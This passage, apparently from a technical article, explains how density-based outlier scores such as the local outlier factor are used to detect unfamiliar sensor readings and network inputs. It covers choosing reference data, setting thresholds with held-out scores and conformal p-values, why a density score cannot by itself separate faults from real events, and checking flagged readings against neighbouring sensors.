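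In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks With Isolation Forest*, Luan, Gu and colleagues (2021) built a runtime monitor of this kind for safety-critical systems. They scored one or more hidden layers with either an isolation forest or LOF and concluded that LOF was promising for both its accuracy and its speed in detecting unfamiliar inputs. Luan's later thesis, *Towards safe and efficient application of deep neural networks*, extends the approach by applying anomaly detection to the hidden layers of a driving network to predict how the network's performance changes as conditions gradually shift.

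Distances between hidden values are more useful than pixel distances because they tend to reflect differences that matter to the network's task. But training also tends to remove information that does not help with the task, so mud that blocks only the sky may hardly change the later layers of a pedestrian detector. That is acceptable if the monitor only protects the pedestrian detector. An early layer or a separate detector for raw image features is a better choice if a technician will use the monitor to decide when to clean the camera.

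Monitoring several layers can catch more out-of-distribution inputs, but it can also increase false alarms. If each of five layers has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on how often the alarms coincide. An engineer who wants at most 0.1% overall can allow each layer 0.02%, or combine the five scores into one and set a single threshold for it.

Every retraining changes the network's hidden values, so a software update that replaces the network requires new stored values and a new threshold, even if the sensors and surroundings stay the same.

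### How LOF compares with its relatives

Comparisons published since the 2021 result support LOF's close relatives more than LOF itself. *Comparative Analysis of OOD Detection Methods Using Deep Learning on Benchmark Datasets* reports tests with handwritten digits as the normal data and random noise or photographs of objects as the unfamiliar inputs. Plain nearest-neighbour distance and kernel density, which estimates how densely data lie around a point, did better than LOF. They also did better than the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from an average while allowing for the spread and correlation of the features.

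A possible reason is that LOF allows larger deviations where the reference data are sparse, as it did for the reading of 38. In a network's hidden layer, low density may only mean that the training data contained few such inputs, and LOF then allows too much deviation where the network has had the least training.

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) compared detectors on two large archives of time series, training networks on one data set and testing whether the detectors could identify series from others. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, a detector based on the classifier's confidence missed 67% of the unfamiliar single-variable series that were most like the normal ones. A nearest-neighbour detector that used learned features missed 14%, and their own method missed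 13%. These results support measuring distances between learned features, but they don't include LOF, so they don't show whether its comparison of densities would improve detection.

In the 2026 solar study, LOF was the best of the three baselines with all four signals, but its false alarm rate would be far too high for most uses.

Small performance differences between detectors deserve little weight. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that minor changes to an image network's architecture made detection results unstable. An engineer should therefore test both LOF and plain nearest-neighbour distance on the actual network, which takes little extra work because they use the same neighbour search.

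### Choosing the reference data

The reference data should cover every condition in which the operator does not want an alarm. For an outdoor thermometer, that means all seasons, and for a machine it means start-up, full load and idling. Jorry and colleagues warn that a detector fitted to a solar installation in one control mode may not work in another, because the signals vary differently. A separate reference set for each mode avoids comparing a reading with examples from the wrong mode, as long as the active mode is known.

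Lunardi and colleagues note that sensing equipment, recording procedures and preprocessing all leave patterns in time-series data. If a technician replaces a thermometer with a model that responds faster, the detector may start to flag normal temperatures as unfamiliar. Reference data should therefore come from the same type of sensor and pass through the same processing as the readings the deployed detector receives.

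A large recording can contain few distinct situations. A sensor that takes one temperature reading a second collects 86,400 readings in a day, but they all come from the same day's weather. Another year of data would help far more than a faster sampling rate. Once the monitor is in service, engineers can also add inputs they have reviewed and judged normal.

The engineer also has to set aside some normal data for choosing the threshold, taken from different days or runs than the reference data. If the engineer splits individual readings between the two sets at random, a held-out reading from 12:00:01 will probably have neighbours from 12:00:00 and 12:00:02 in the reference data. Its score will then be unrealistically low, and so will the threshold. Overlapping windows make the problem worse because the two sets then share some samples.

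### Faults hidden in the reference data

Engineers rarely label every reading in a long recording, so the data they take to be normal may contain faults and events. If the same fault recurs in that data, the detector can fail to flag it.

Suppose a thermometer returns −40 °C whenever its cable comes loose. The normal readings lie near 20 °C, with a mean reachability distance of 0.5 degrees and therefore a density of 2. With k = 20, the LOF of a new reading of −40 depends on how many copies of −40 are already in the reference data:

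| Copies of −40 in the reference data | Approximate LOF of a new −40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 19 | 7 |
| 20 | 1 |

With no copies, all 20 neighbours are normal readings about 60 degrees away. The new reading's density is therefore about 1/60, and its LOF is the normal readings' density of 2 divided by 1/60, or about 120. Each copy replaces one of these normal neighbours. With up to 20 copies, each copy's 20th nearest neighbour is a normal reading 60 degrees away. LOF uses this k-distance as a minimum when it measures distances to the copy, so the copy's density is also about 1/60. At 20 copies, all the neighbours have the same density as the new reading, so its LOF is 1.

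With more than 20 copies, the faulty readings form a dense group of their own, and a new one among them still scores about 1 if they vary slightly. If they are identical, the formula divides infinity by infinity, but scikit-learn limits the density, so the score is again 1. Plain nearest-neighbour distance has the same weakness, because with 20 copies the distance to the 20th neighbour is zero.

At one reading a second, a cable that was loose for 20 seconds during data collection is enough to hide the same fault from the detector later. A larger k offers limited protection, since an hour with a loose cable adds 3,600 copies of the faulty reading to the reference data. The detector can miss real events for the same reason. If the reference data include one long storm, the next similar storm may raise no alarm, which is a problem only if the operator wants alerts for storms.

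Searching the reference data with LOF at the usual k will miss these repeated faults. It is better to start with maintenance records and a search for long runs of identical values and small groups far from the rest. Thinning the data also helps. If the engineer keeps one reading every five minutes, an hour-long fault leaves about 12 copies, fewer than k = 20, although several such faults could together leave more than 20.

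Automatically deleting every high-scoring reading is risky because rare but normal conditions also score high, and a monitor trained without them would flag them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) reports that removing erroneous training samples produced better monitors, which gives some support for careful cleaning. Its experiments judged monitors by how well they caught a network's wrong predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about faults in sensor recordings.

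### Setting the threshold from held-out scores

scikit-learn's default cut-off of 1.5 has no fixed relation to the false alarm rate. A LOF of 1.5 may be very rare in one set of normal data and common in another. A more direct method is to score the held-out normal data and use a quantile of the scores, the value that a chosen share of them exceeds. With 10,000 held-out scores and a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the engineer puts the threshold between the 10th and 11th highest, so that 10 of the 10,000 exceed it.

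The reference data's own scores are a poor basis for setting the threshold. Jorry and colleagues set scikit-learn's contamination parameter to 0.1 for LOF, which places the threshold so that 10% of the reference data exceed it. On the normal test windows, the false alarm rate was 28.6%, nearly three times that share. One passage of the paper gives LOF's false alarm rate as 0.1, but the accuracy and precision in the results table match only the 28.6% rate.

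Another common rule sets limits at a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. Jorry and colleagues use two for their kernel method. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, about 4.6% of normal inputs fall outside these limits. For other distributions the share can be much larger, and Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that it is at most 25%. Jorry and colleagues acknowledge that measurements from solar installations often aren't Gaussian and suggest using a quantile of an estimated score distribution as an improvement.

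Unlabelled faults in the held-out data raise the threshold. Suppose 20 of 10,000 held-out readings are faults and have the 20 highest scores. A threshold between the 10th and 11th highest scores then splits the faults in half, so about half of similar faults in service will raise no alarm. The engineer therefore has to check the highest held-out scores by hand before using them to set the threshold.

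### What the rate means in a day

A sensor that takes one reading a second produces 86,400 readings a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes on average. If a real fault occurs once a week, the operator gets about 600 false alarms for each real fault. A site with 100 such sensors gets about 8,640 false alarms a day.

It makes more sense to set the threshold by the number of alarms that people can handle. If a sensor takes one reading per second and a technician has time to check five false alarms a day from it, the false alarm rate can be at most 5/86,400, or about 0.006%. The 5% rate that researchers often use to compare detectors would give 4,320 false alarms a day.

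Requiring two flagged readings in a row reduces the number of false alarms. If readings were independent, a 0.1% false alarm rate would become 0.0001%, or one false alarm every 12 days. But an unusual but harmless temperature usually lasts longer than a second, so consecutive false alarms are much more common than that. The rule also delays each alarm by one reading and misses any spike that affects only one reading.

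### The conformal version

A quantile computed from a limited sample is only an estimate of the true one. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that provide guarantees for finite samples, and it needs only a small change to the rule. Let n be the number of held-out scores, here called calibration scores, and let s be the score of a new input. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

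The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false alarm rate. For example, if 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as s, then p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. With α = 0.1%, the monitor does not raise an alarm.

The threshold guarantees that a new normal input raises an alarm with probability at most α. If the input comes from the same source as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when ranked with the n calibration scores, so the chance that it falls in the top 0.1% of positions, for example, is at most 0.1%. This holds for any shape of score distribution and for LOF, an isolation forest or any other score whose settings and reference data were fixed before calibration.

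The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a low false alarm rate requires a large calibration set:

| False alarm rate α | False alarms a day at one reading a second | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,320 | 19 |
| 1% | 864 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9,999 |
| 1/86,400 | 1 | 86,399 |

These minimum sizes are barely adequate, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 independent scores and α = 0.1%, the monitor flags only inputs that score higher than every calibration example. The highest calibration score may be unusually low by chance, so the monitor's actual false alarm rate has about a 14% chance of being more than twice the target. With 9,999 scores, that chance is about 0.5%.

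The guarantee also limits only false alarms, not the number of faults or events the monitor misses. A p-value of 0.1% does not mean that the reading has a 0.1% chance of being normal.

Its main assumption is that new normal data resemble the calibration data. Formally, the calibration inputs and the new normal input must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A monitor calibrated in summer fails this condition in winter, and a slowly ageing sensor fails it a little more each month. In Alsawadi and Bilal's data, a threshold calibrated on more runs like the first five would probably still have flagged much of the sixth, the normal test run, because the environment and the vehicle's program had changed. Readings taken one second apart are not exchangeable either, so a day's 86,400 scores contain far less information than the same number of independent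 ones.

Even when the assumption holds, the false alarms can be concentrated in one condition. Suppose it rains 1% of the time, and the monitor flags 10% of normal readings in rain and none in dry weather. The overall rate is 0.1%, but a driver in the rain gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Calibrating rain and dry weather separately gives each its own guarantee, but this requires a signal that identifies the condition, such as the wiper switch, and separate calibration data for each. With only 200 normal readings from rain, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%, so a monitor with α = 0.1% would never raise an alarm in the rain.

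## Why a density score cannot by itself tell a fault from an event

In the eight-temperature example, a reading of 20.8 °C has a LOF of 3.67. The score is the same whether the room has warmed or the sensor has drifted by half a degree, because the calculation uses only the new reading and the stored reference data. Calibrating the threshold more carefully doesn't help, because the threshold controls how often normal readings raise an alarm and doesn't identify what caused the other alarms.

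### The probability of a fault

Suppose a reading is abnormal and that either a fault or an event caused it, but not both. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it was a fault:

P(fault | x) = πF pF(x) / (πF pF(x) + πE pE(x)).

- x is the reading, and P(fault | x) is the probability that a fault produced it.
- πF is the share of all readings that are faulty, and πE is the share that correctly report a rare event.
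- pF(x) is the share of faulty readings that have the value x, and pE(x) is the share of event readings that have it. On a continuous scale, both are probability densities.

The numerator is how often faulty readings of x occur, and the denominator is how often abnormal readings of x occur for either reason. The same relation is simpler as odds:

P(fault | x) / P(event | x) = (πF / πE) × (pF(x) / pE(x)).

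Normal data do not appear in this expression. They matter for deciding whether x is abnormal, and LOF is a reasonable tool for that. Once x is judged abnormal, its rarity among normal readings has no further effect on the odds of a fault versus an event.

Both π terms count readings rather than episodes, so at one reading a second, a fault that lasts a day counts 86,400 times. Zhang and colleagues observe that errors may be frequent while events are far less probable, which means that πF/πE may be large. If faulty readings outnumber event readings by 99 to 1, a value has to be 99 times as common among event readings as among faulty ones for the two causes to be equally likely. A monitor that labelled every abnormal reading a fault would be right 99% of the time and would miss every event.

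Assuming a single cause is a simplification. A fire that both heats and damages a thermometer is an event and a fault, and a fuller formula would have a third term for such cases. That term would not depend on the normal data either.

### One score, opposite verdicts

Suppose three rooms have the same type of thermometer and the same eight reference temperatures. All three thermometers now read 20.8, which scores 3.67. The table gives invented counts for 10 million readings in each room, or about four months at one reading a second.

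| Room | Faulty readings | Event readings | Faulty readings of 20.8 | Event readings of 20.8 | P(fault) at 20.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 180 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 90% |
| B | 1,000 | 9,000 | 20 (2%) | 180 (2%) | 10% |
| C | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 (0.1%) | 81 (8.1%) | 10% |

Room A has an old sensor that often drifts, while room B has a new sensor and a door that people leave open. A reading of 20.8 is equally typical of faults and events in both rooms, so the verdicts differ only because faults and events occur at different rates in the two rooms.

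Faults are nine times as common as events in room C, as they are in room A, but a reading of 20.8 in room C is more likely to be an event. The usual fault there is a loose cable that returns −40, so faulty readings are rarely 20.8. The usual event is a warm draught that raises the temperature by about half a degree. An engineer who knew only how common faults and events were would wrongly call the reading a fault.

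The three scores are identical, so no cut-off can separate their causes. A higher score also does not make a fault more likely in general. A reading of −40 from a loose cable and a reading of 70 from a fire both score very high because both lie far from the reference data.

### The fault that raises no alarm

A thermometer stuck at an ordinary temperature raises no alarm, and its LOF can be below 1. If it sticks at 20.12, its two nearest neighbours are 20.1 and 20.2. Each has a k-distance of 0.1, so both reachability distances are 0.1. The reading's density is therefore 10, compared with 6.67 for its neighbours, and its LOF is about 0.67.

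A sensor usually sticks at a value it would have returned anyway, so stuck values have roughly the same distribution as normal ones. A single such reading therefore leaves the probability of a fault at about its base rate. A temperature sensor stuck at 20.12 will also keep returning 20.12 if the room catches fire, so a monitor that missed the fault can miss the event as well.

### Why a better density estimate does not remove the problem

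A large generative model may estimate density better than LOF, which is fairly crude, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density is not enough even for the easier task of separating normal inputs from all others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is out of distribution is proportional to p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p(x | OOD) is the density of out-of-distribution inputs. p(x) alone does not determine that ratio.

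In a simple example, normal data comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and unusual data from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly is centred at 0 and rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. It ranks a random unusual input above a random normal one about 85.5% of the time. A model centred far to the left fits the normal data very badly, but it rates higher values as more suspicious, which is the right order here, and it ranks the unusual input above the normal one about 92.1% of the time.

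Li and colleagues found the same conflict in image data. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features of an image network, then made the fit progressively worse by replacing the estimated covariances with a trivial one. Detection improved at every step. A closer fit to normal data therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. The result isn't a reason to prefer bad density models, though, because whether a worse fit helps or hurts depends on where the unusual inputs lie.

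Density scores have a more basic problem when used to separate faults from events. Suppose the normal data are still centred on 0, and that faults and events are equally frequent and follow Gaussians with unit variance, centred on 2 and −2 respectively. A perfect density model of the normal data gives readings of 2 and −2 the same score. But a reading of 2 is about 3,000 times as likely to come from a fault as from an event, and a reading of −2 is about 3,000 times as likely to come from an event. Swapping the fault and event distributions would reverse these odds without changing any score, because the score depends only on the normal data.

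A density score also depends on the scale on which the engineer records the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that an invertible change of representation, which loses no information, can give the points almost any chosen ranking by density. LOF has a similar weakness because it uses distances. For a light sensor, the step from 10 to 20 lux is a tenth the size of the step from 1,000 to 1,100 lux on a linear scale, but about seven times as large on a logarithmic scale. The ratio pF(x)/pE(x) does not have this problem, because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor.

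Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios that include an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. They also note that scoring by density alone amounts to comparing normal data with a uniform distribution. An engineer who uses a plain density score is therefore assuming that abnormal readings are uniformly distributed, which is not very plausible.

### Values that no event produces

One reply to the argument is that only a fault could produce some readings. If no event can produce x, then pE(x) = 0 and the probability of a fault is 1, however rare faults are. A temperature of −300 °C is below absolute zero, so no event in the room could produce it. The same is true of a missing value or a negative distance.

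In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) tested a set of rules based partly on such signatures. He injected 2,942 disturbances of thirteen kinds into simulated streams from a tank and a heated vessel. Some were real changes in the process, and the rest were instrument failures or data corrupted on the way to the software. When the rules detected a fault with a distinctive pattern, such as a run of zeros, a missing value or a stuck sensor, they identified the right cause at least 99.1% of the time. The simulation contained only disturbances its designer had thought of, so this figure doesn't show how the rules would classify an unforeseen event.

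The reply fails for faults that return possible values, such as the drift to 20.8 and the sensor stuck at 20.12. It is also dangerous when "impossible" only means "never recorded". Suppose the highest temperature ever measured at a forest station is 41 °C, and an engineer sets the monitor to treat anything above 50 °C as a fault. When a fire first reaches the sensor, it reads 70 °C, and the monitor discards the reading. Setting pE(x) to zero is the strongest assumption available, because no value of the other terms can outweigh it. It should rest on physics or the sensor's design, not only on past readings.

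### Learning from labelled faults

A second reply is to estimate pF from faults that technicians have diagnosed. This can work well for a sensor with a few recurring failures. If twenty loose cables have produced readings near −40, another reading near −40 probably comes from a loose cable.

Such records are often sparse. *SensorWF* (2026), which presents a software framework for analysing scientific time series, notes that labelled fault data are scarce for most scientific instruments, which is why unsupervised detection is the most common approach for them. The records are also likely to be biased, because technicians mostly label faults that raised an alarm. Stuck sensors that returned ordinary values would be missing, so the estimated pF would be too low at those values.

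Even if the engineer knows pF exactly, pE is still unknown, and events are usually rarer than faults. The engineer can assume that event temperatures are spread evenly over some range, but whether a reading is judged a fault or an event may then depend on the range chosen. Suppose faults and events are equally common and 0.15% of faulty readings are 20.8 °C. If event readings are spread over 0 to 50 °C in steps of a tenth of a degree, about 0.2% of them are 20.8 °C, and the probability that such a reading is a fault is 43%. If they are spread over 0 to 100 °C, the share falls to about 0.1% and the probability rises to 60%. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) makes the general point that a more informed assumption about anomalies can improve detection if it matches real anomalies, and that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated.

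Unlabelled readings collected in service can help with part of this. Scott and Blanchard, in *Novelty detection*, propose training a classifier to separate known normal data from an unlabelled sample that may contain novelties. At best, this shows how often abnormal readings of each value occur, which is the denominator of the formula, but not how that total divides between faults and events. Someone still has to supply labels for that.

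The hardest case is an event unlike any in the records. Suppose the records for a heated room contain faults from loose cables, with readings around −40 degrees, and overheating events, with readings around 30. An engineer models each group as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. One winter night a window breaks and the thermometer correctly reads −15. This reading is five standard deviations from the typical fault and nine from the typical event. If faults and events are equally common, the formula gives odds of more than a trillion to one in favour of a fault. The arithmetic is right, but the assumed pE describes only overheating, so it gives almost no density to the cold reading from a broken window.

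A partial remedy is to return "undetermined" when x is implausible under both known causes. In this example, that would catch the −15 but not a new event whose readings happened to fall near −40.

Li and colleagues tested a related idea by adding a class for unfamiliar objects to an image classifier. They trained the network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then handled bottles and cans fairly well, since these resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Labelled events would probably likewise help with later events of a similar kind, but much less with the first event of a new kind.

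### Using a richer input

The most promising reply is to let x be a minute of readings, or the readings of several sensors, instead of a single reading. The formula still holds, and faults and events that overlap in a single value may not overlap in this larger x.

The stuck sensor is the clearest case. Suppose noise and rounding make a healthy thermometer repeat its previous reading 30% of the time, independently at each step. The chance of sixty identical readings in a row is 0.3⁵⁹, or about 10⁻³¹, so a minute at exactly 20.12 is almost certainly a fault. But if the sensor rounds coarsely and the room is steady, it may repeat itself 99% of the time, and a healthy sensor then has a 55% chance of giving sixty identical readings. Klymenko ran into this problem when he injected faults into recorded industrial signals. His method switched off its checks for exact repeats on two coarsely rounded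 channels, and it detected 62.5% of stuck sensors over all eight channels, compared with 99.6% in the simulations.

A longer window does not always help. Klymenko proves that a sudden constant error and an equal real step produce the same distribution of readings on one channel, so no test on those readings alone can separate them better than chance. In the formula, pF(x) equals pE(x) for the whole series, so the probability of a fault is πF/(πF + πE). The same holds for a steady drift and a real trend, if the trend is slow enough to be physically possible.

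Knowledge from outside the density score can help tell a fault from an event. If a room cannot warm by more than 0.1 °C a second, a rise of 0.5 °C within one second must be an error, while the same rise over five seconds could be real. When Klymenko removed this kind of test from his method, the share of detected sudden offsets that it attributed to the instrument fell from 99.1% to zero.

However, a limit on the rate of change is an assumption about pE, and a new event can violate it. In the recorded signals, the background sometimes changed faster than the declared limit, and the method wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 injected process shifts it detected to the instrument. An explosion that heated the air faster than any earlier event would look like a fault for the same reason.

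A second sensor can help distinguish faults from events that look the same in one sensor's data. In a tank, for example, flow meters on the pipes show how fast the true level is changing. If the level sensor drifts, the gap between its reading and the level implied by the flow grows in proportion to time, while random error in the accumulated flow grows only with the square root of time, so even a slow drift eventually shows up. In Klymenko's simulations, the method attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument with one channel, but 198 of 213 with an added measurement of the rate of change. The simulated faults never affected that second measurement, which is an optimistic assumption for real sensors that share a power supply.

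Adding inputs does not change what a density score measures. A window from a stuck sensor and a window in which a real storm doubles the usual variation can both lie far from the reference data and get the same local outlier factor (LOF). To tell them apart, the monitor has to use the features themselves, such as variance within the window or agreement between neighbouring sensors.

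## Checking a flagged reading against other sensors

If one thermometer in a forest reads 70 °C, the thermometers around it can help show whether there is a fire. If they are also hot, the heat is probably real, but if they still read 20 °C, the first thermometer is probably broken. This inference relies on faults occurring independently in each sensor and events affecting neighbouring sensors together.

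Under this assumption, each neighbour adds separate evidence. Suppose that a fault is ten times as likely as an event before the check, and that three neighbours also deviate from normal. Each would deviate with probability 0.8 in an event, but only 0.01 if the flagged sensor had an independent fault. Each deviating neighbour then multiplies the odds of an event by 0.8/0.01, or 80, and three multiply them by 80³, or 512,000. The odds of an event therefore rise from 1:10 to 51,200:1. If none of the three deviated, the odds would be about 1,200:1 in favour of a fault.

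### A vote among neighbours

Krishnamachari and Iyengar (2004), in *Distributed Bayesian Algorithms for Fault-Tolerant Event Region Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, built a procedure on this assumption. They knew of no earlier proposal for telling faults from events in sensor networks. In their example, sensors spread over an area measure the concentration of a chemical. Each sensor compares its measurement with a preset limit and reports it as normal or unusual. The report is wrong with the same probability p whether the true value is normal or unusual.

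The sensor then asks its N neighbours for their values. If k of them agree with it, its confidence in its own value is

(1 − p)k / ((1 − p)k + p(N − k)).

This is Bayes' rule, with k/N as the probability of the value before counting the sensor's own measurement. The sensor keeps its value if the confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise switches to the opposite value. Krishnamachari and Iyengar prove that a threshold of 1 − p gives the fewest errors on average, and that this is equivalent to keeping a value when at least half the neighbours report the same one. The sensor can apply this rule without a value for p, as long as p is below 50%.

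With p = 10% and four neighbours, the threshold is 90%. The table compares the formula with a fuller calculation that starts from even odds and treats each neighbour's value as separate evidence.

| Neighbours that agree | Confidence from the formula | Probability from the fuller calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 99.998% |

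Both calculations favour keeping the value when two or more neighbours agree, so the vote is sound under the model. But operators shouldn't read the formula's confidence as a probability, because a value that three of four neighbours contradict is much less trustworthy than the formula's 75% confidence implies. Neither calculation accounts for how rare events are, and doing so would lower the probability that an unusual value is correct.

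In Krishnamachari and Iyengar's analysis and simulations, the best threshold corrects 85 to 95% of faults when up to 10% of the sensors are faulty. A variant that keeps each value with probability equal to the confidence corrects just over 75%. Chen, Lam and Fan corrected several of the paper's errors in *Comments on "Distributed Bayesian algorithms for fault-tolerant event region detection"* (2005), but a direct calculation from the model gives similar figures. If 1,000 sensors have four neighbours each and the fault rate is 10%, about 100 report the wrong value. The vote corrects about 95 of these and wrongly overrules about 3 of the 900 correct ones, so about 9 errors remain. At a fault rate of 25%, the vote only reduces the errors from 250 to about 104, because faulty neighbours more often outvote a working sensor.

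These figures rely on the assumption that a sensor and its neighbours are either all inside the event or all outside it, which is false at the event's boundary. Suppose the sensors form a square grid, each with four neighbours, and a fire has reached only two adjacent sensors. Each has one hot neighbour out of four, so the vote changes both readings to normal and erases the fire. Once the fire covers a square of four sensors, each has two hot neighbours and the vote keeps all four readings. The procedure therefore tends to delete an event when it is smallest, which for a fire is when a warning is most useful.

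### Comparing how unusual the neighbours are

For the vote, someone must decide in advance which measurements count as unusual. *An Online Outlier Detection Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga, 2008) instead lets each sensor learn this from its own data. It uses a one-class support vector machine, simplified so that a small sensor node can run it. Each node applies a mathematical transformation to its recent measurements, fits a boundary at a certain radius around their centre, and sends the radius to its neighbours.

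A new reading is an outlier if its distance from the centre exceeds both the node's own radius and the median radius of its neighbours. The node then requests the distance of each neighbour's current reading from that neighbour's own centre. It reports a possible event if the median of these distances exceeds the neighbours' median radius, and both this median and the outlier's distance exceed the median radius of the whole group. Otherwise it reports a possible error. Using medians prevents one faulty neighbour from determining the result, and requesting the distances only after an outlier saves battery power.

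However, a reading's distance from the centre does not show whether it is too high or too low. If the flagged thermometer reads far too hot while most of its neighbours read unusually cold, the rule can report an event even though the readings contradict one another. Comparing the actual temperatures would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the outlier detector on simulated data and on temperature and humidity readings from seven sensors in an Intel laboratory. The detector found all the outliers in most settings and raised fewer false alarms than an earlier method. The researchers did not test the rule for separating events from errors, leaving that to future work.

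Later methods add evidence from earlier readings. *Fault-tolerant algorithm for event region detection in wireless sensor networks* relies on many events persisting over time as well as spreading over an area. *Online Fault-Tolerant Dynamic Event Region Detection in Sensor Networks via Trust Model* (2016) gives each sensor a trust index within a group and ignores its reading while the index is below a threshold. Either method could help with a sensor that often disagrees with its neighbours when no real event explains the difference, but a sensor that regularly detects small local events could also lose trust.

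### Different sensors on one machine

Sensors that measure different quantities can still help check a flagged reading. A drone's accelerometer, gyroscope and barometer all respond to its movement, so a real manoeuvre usually changes several signals in related ways. Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech (2024), in *Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones*, used such relationships to detect faults. They treated a constant value, a drift or an abrupt jump as suspicious. They counted two sensors as related if the absolute correlation between their readings exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

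They compared four versions of the detector:

- The simple version computes correlations in the first half of a short time window. If a sensor shows a suspicious pattern in the second half and no correlated sensor shows the same one, the detector reports a fault.
- The extended version learns correlations from whole fault-free flights and records which patterns occurred together. It accepts a suspicious pattern if a correlated sensor shows a pattern that accompanied it in those flights.
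- The combined version runs the extended check first and the simple check if the first finds no fault. It detects more faults than the simple version but had the highest false alarm rate of the four.
- The knowledge-based version also records the normal size of each pattern. For example, one sensor may drift with a slope between −5 and 5 while another fluctuates between 2 and 4.

The recorded ranges matter because so many combinations of patterns occur in normal flight. If a sensor's drift has occurred alongside every possible pattern in a correlated sensor, the extended version will never report that drift as a fault, however steep it is.

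Roshanski and colleagues recorded 30 flights of a military quadcopter, totaling about 17 hours, with varying wind, speed and altitude. They added artificial faults to every second time window and tested windows of 6 to 20 seconds. The knowledge-based version detected 98% of the faults on average, counting a detection only if it identified the right sensor, and raised false alarms in 0.03% of the windows. If ten-second windows don't overlap, that is one false alarm in about nine hours of flight. This estimate is based on very few false alarms because there were only 17 hours of recordings.

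The test had no labelled rare events, so it doesn't show how the detector would classify a bird strike or an exceptional gust. The detector's design suggests that it would often report them as faults. It reports a fault whenever a suspicious pattern has no familiar counterpart in a correlated sensor, and an event unlike anything in the training flights may well produce such a pattern.

### When one cause affects several sensors

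Several sensors can fail at once from a single cause, such as a dust storm, a dead power supply or a bad software update. This is called a common-cause failure. Krishnamachari and Iyengar assume that sensors fail independently, arguing that most failures come from manufacturing imperfections, which are unrelated to a sensor's location. But a manufacturing flaw can affect a whole batch, and an operator may have bought every sensor in the network from that batch.

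Shared causes of faults greatly weaken the evidence from neighbours, even when those causes are rare. In the example with three deviating neighbours, suppose that 2% of faults affect all the sensors at once. The probability that all three neighbours deviate during a fault then rises from 0.01³, or one in a million, to just over 0.02, while the probability during an event is still 0.8³, or 0.512. The odds of an event are therefore 0.1 × 0.512/0.02, or about 2.6 to 1, instead of 51,200 to 1.

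Adding neighbours doesn't solve the problem. If ten neighbours all deviate, the odds are about a billion billion to 1 for an event when faults are treated as independent, but nearly 2 to 1 for a fault when the 2% of common-cause faults are included. This is because an event would usually leave one or two of the ten unaffected, while the common cause in this example affects them all. Perfect agreement among many sensors can therefore be a reason to check their shared equipment.

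With three neighbours, odds of 100 to 1 in favour of an event would require common causes to account for no more than about one fault in 2,000. Few operators have diagnosed enough faults to know whether that is true of their sensors. Disagreement between sensors is more reliable evidence of a fault than agreement is of an event. If none of the three neighbours deviates, the odds remain about 1,200 to 1 in favour of a fault, because a common cause would have affected the neighbours too.

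### Rain gauges that report zero

In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, an Oregon State University dissertation, Tematelewo (2024) studied a rain gauge fault that requires comparison with other sensors to detect. Dust or debris can block the gauge's opening, so that it reports zero whatever the weather. Zero is also the most common correct reading in most places, so a blocked gauge looks normal by itself, as does a thermometer stuck at an ordinary temperature. The blockage becomes noticeable only when it rains nearby.

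A rain gauge that reads zero while its neighbours record rain may be right, because it can rain at one station and stay dry a few kilometres away. Suppose there are 50 days a year when the neighbours have rain, and a working gauge correctly reads zero on 20% of them, independently each time. If three zeros in a row on these days raise an alarm, about 27% of working gauges will raise a false alarm during the year. If the rule requires five, about 1% will. But with about one such day a week, the five-zero rule takes about five weeks to detect a broken gauge. Checks on real gauges involve the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

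Tematelewo compared four methods, all using daily totals:

- The median filter, which the dissertation calls the FZ-filter, takes the median rainfall of the neighbouring gauges. If it is above zero and the gauge reports zero, the day counts as evidence of a blockage. After a set number of such days in a row, ignoring dry days, the filter raises an alarm.
- Kernel regression predicts a gauge's rainfall as a weighted average of the others, with weights that fall with distance. A large enough squared error counts as evidence.
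- The joint Gaussian model learns from past data how rainfall varies across the whole network. It predicts each gauge's rainfall from all the others and judges the error against the uncertainty of the prediction.
- The conditional mixture model uses up to five stations within 100 km. One part estimates the probability of rain at the gauge, another estimates the amount, and a reading that is improbable under both counts as evidence.

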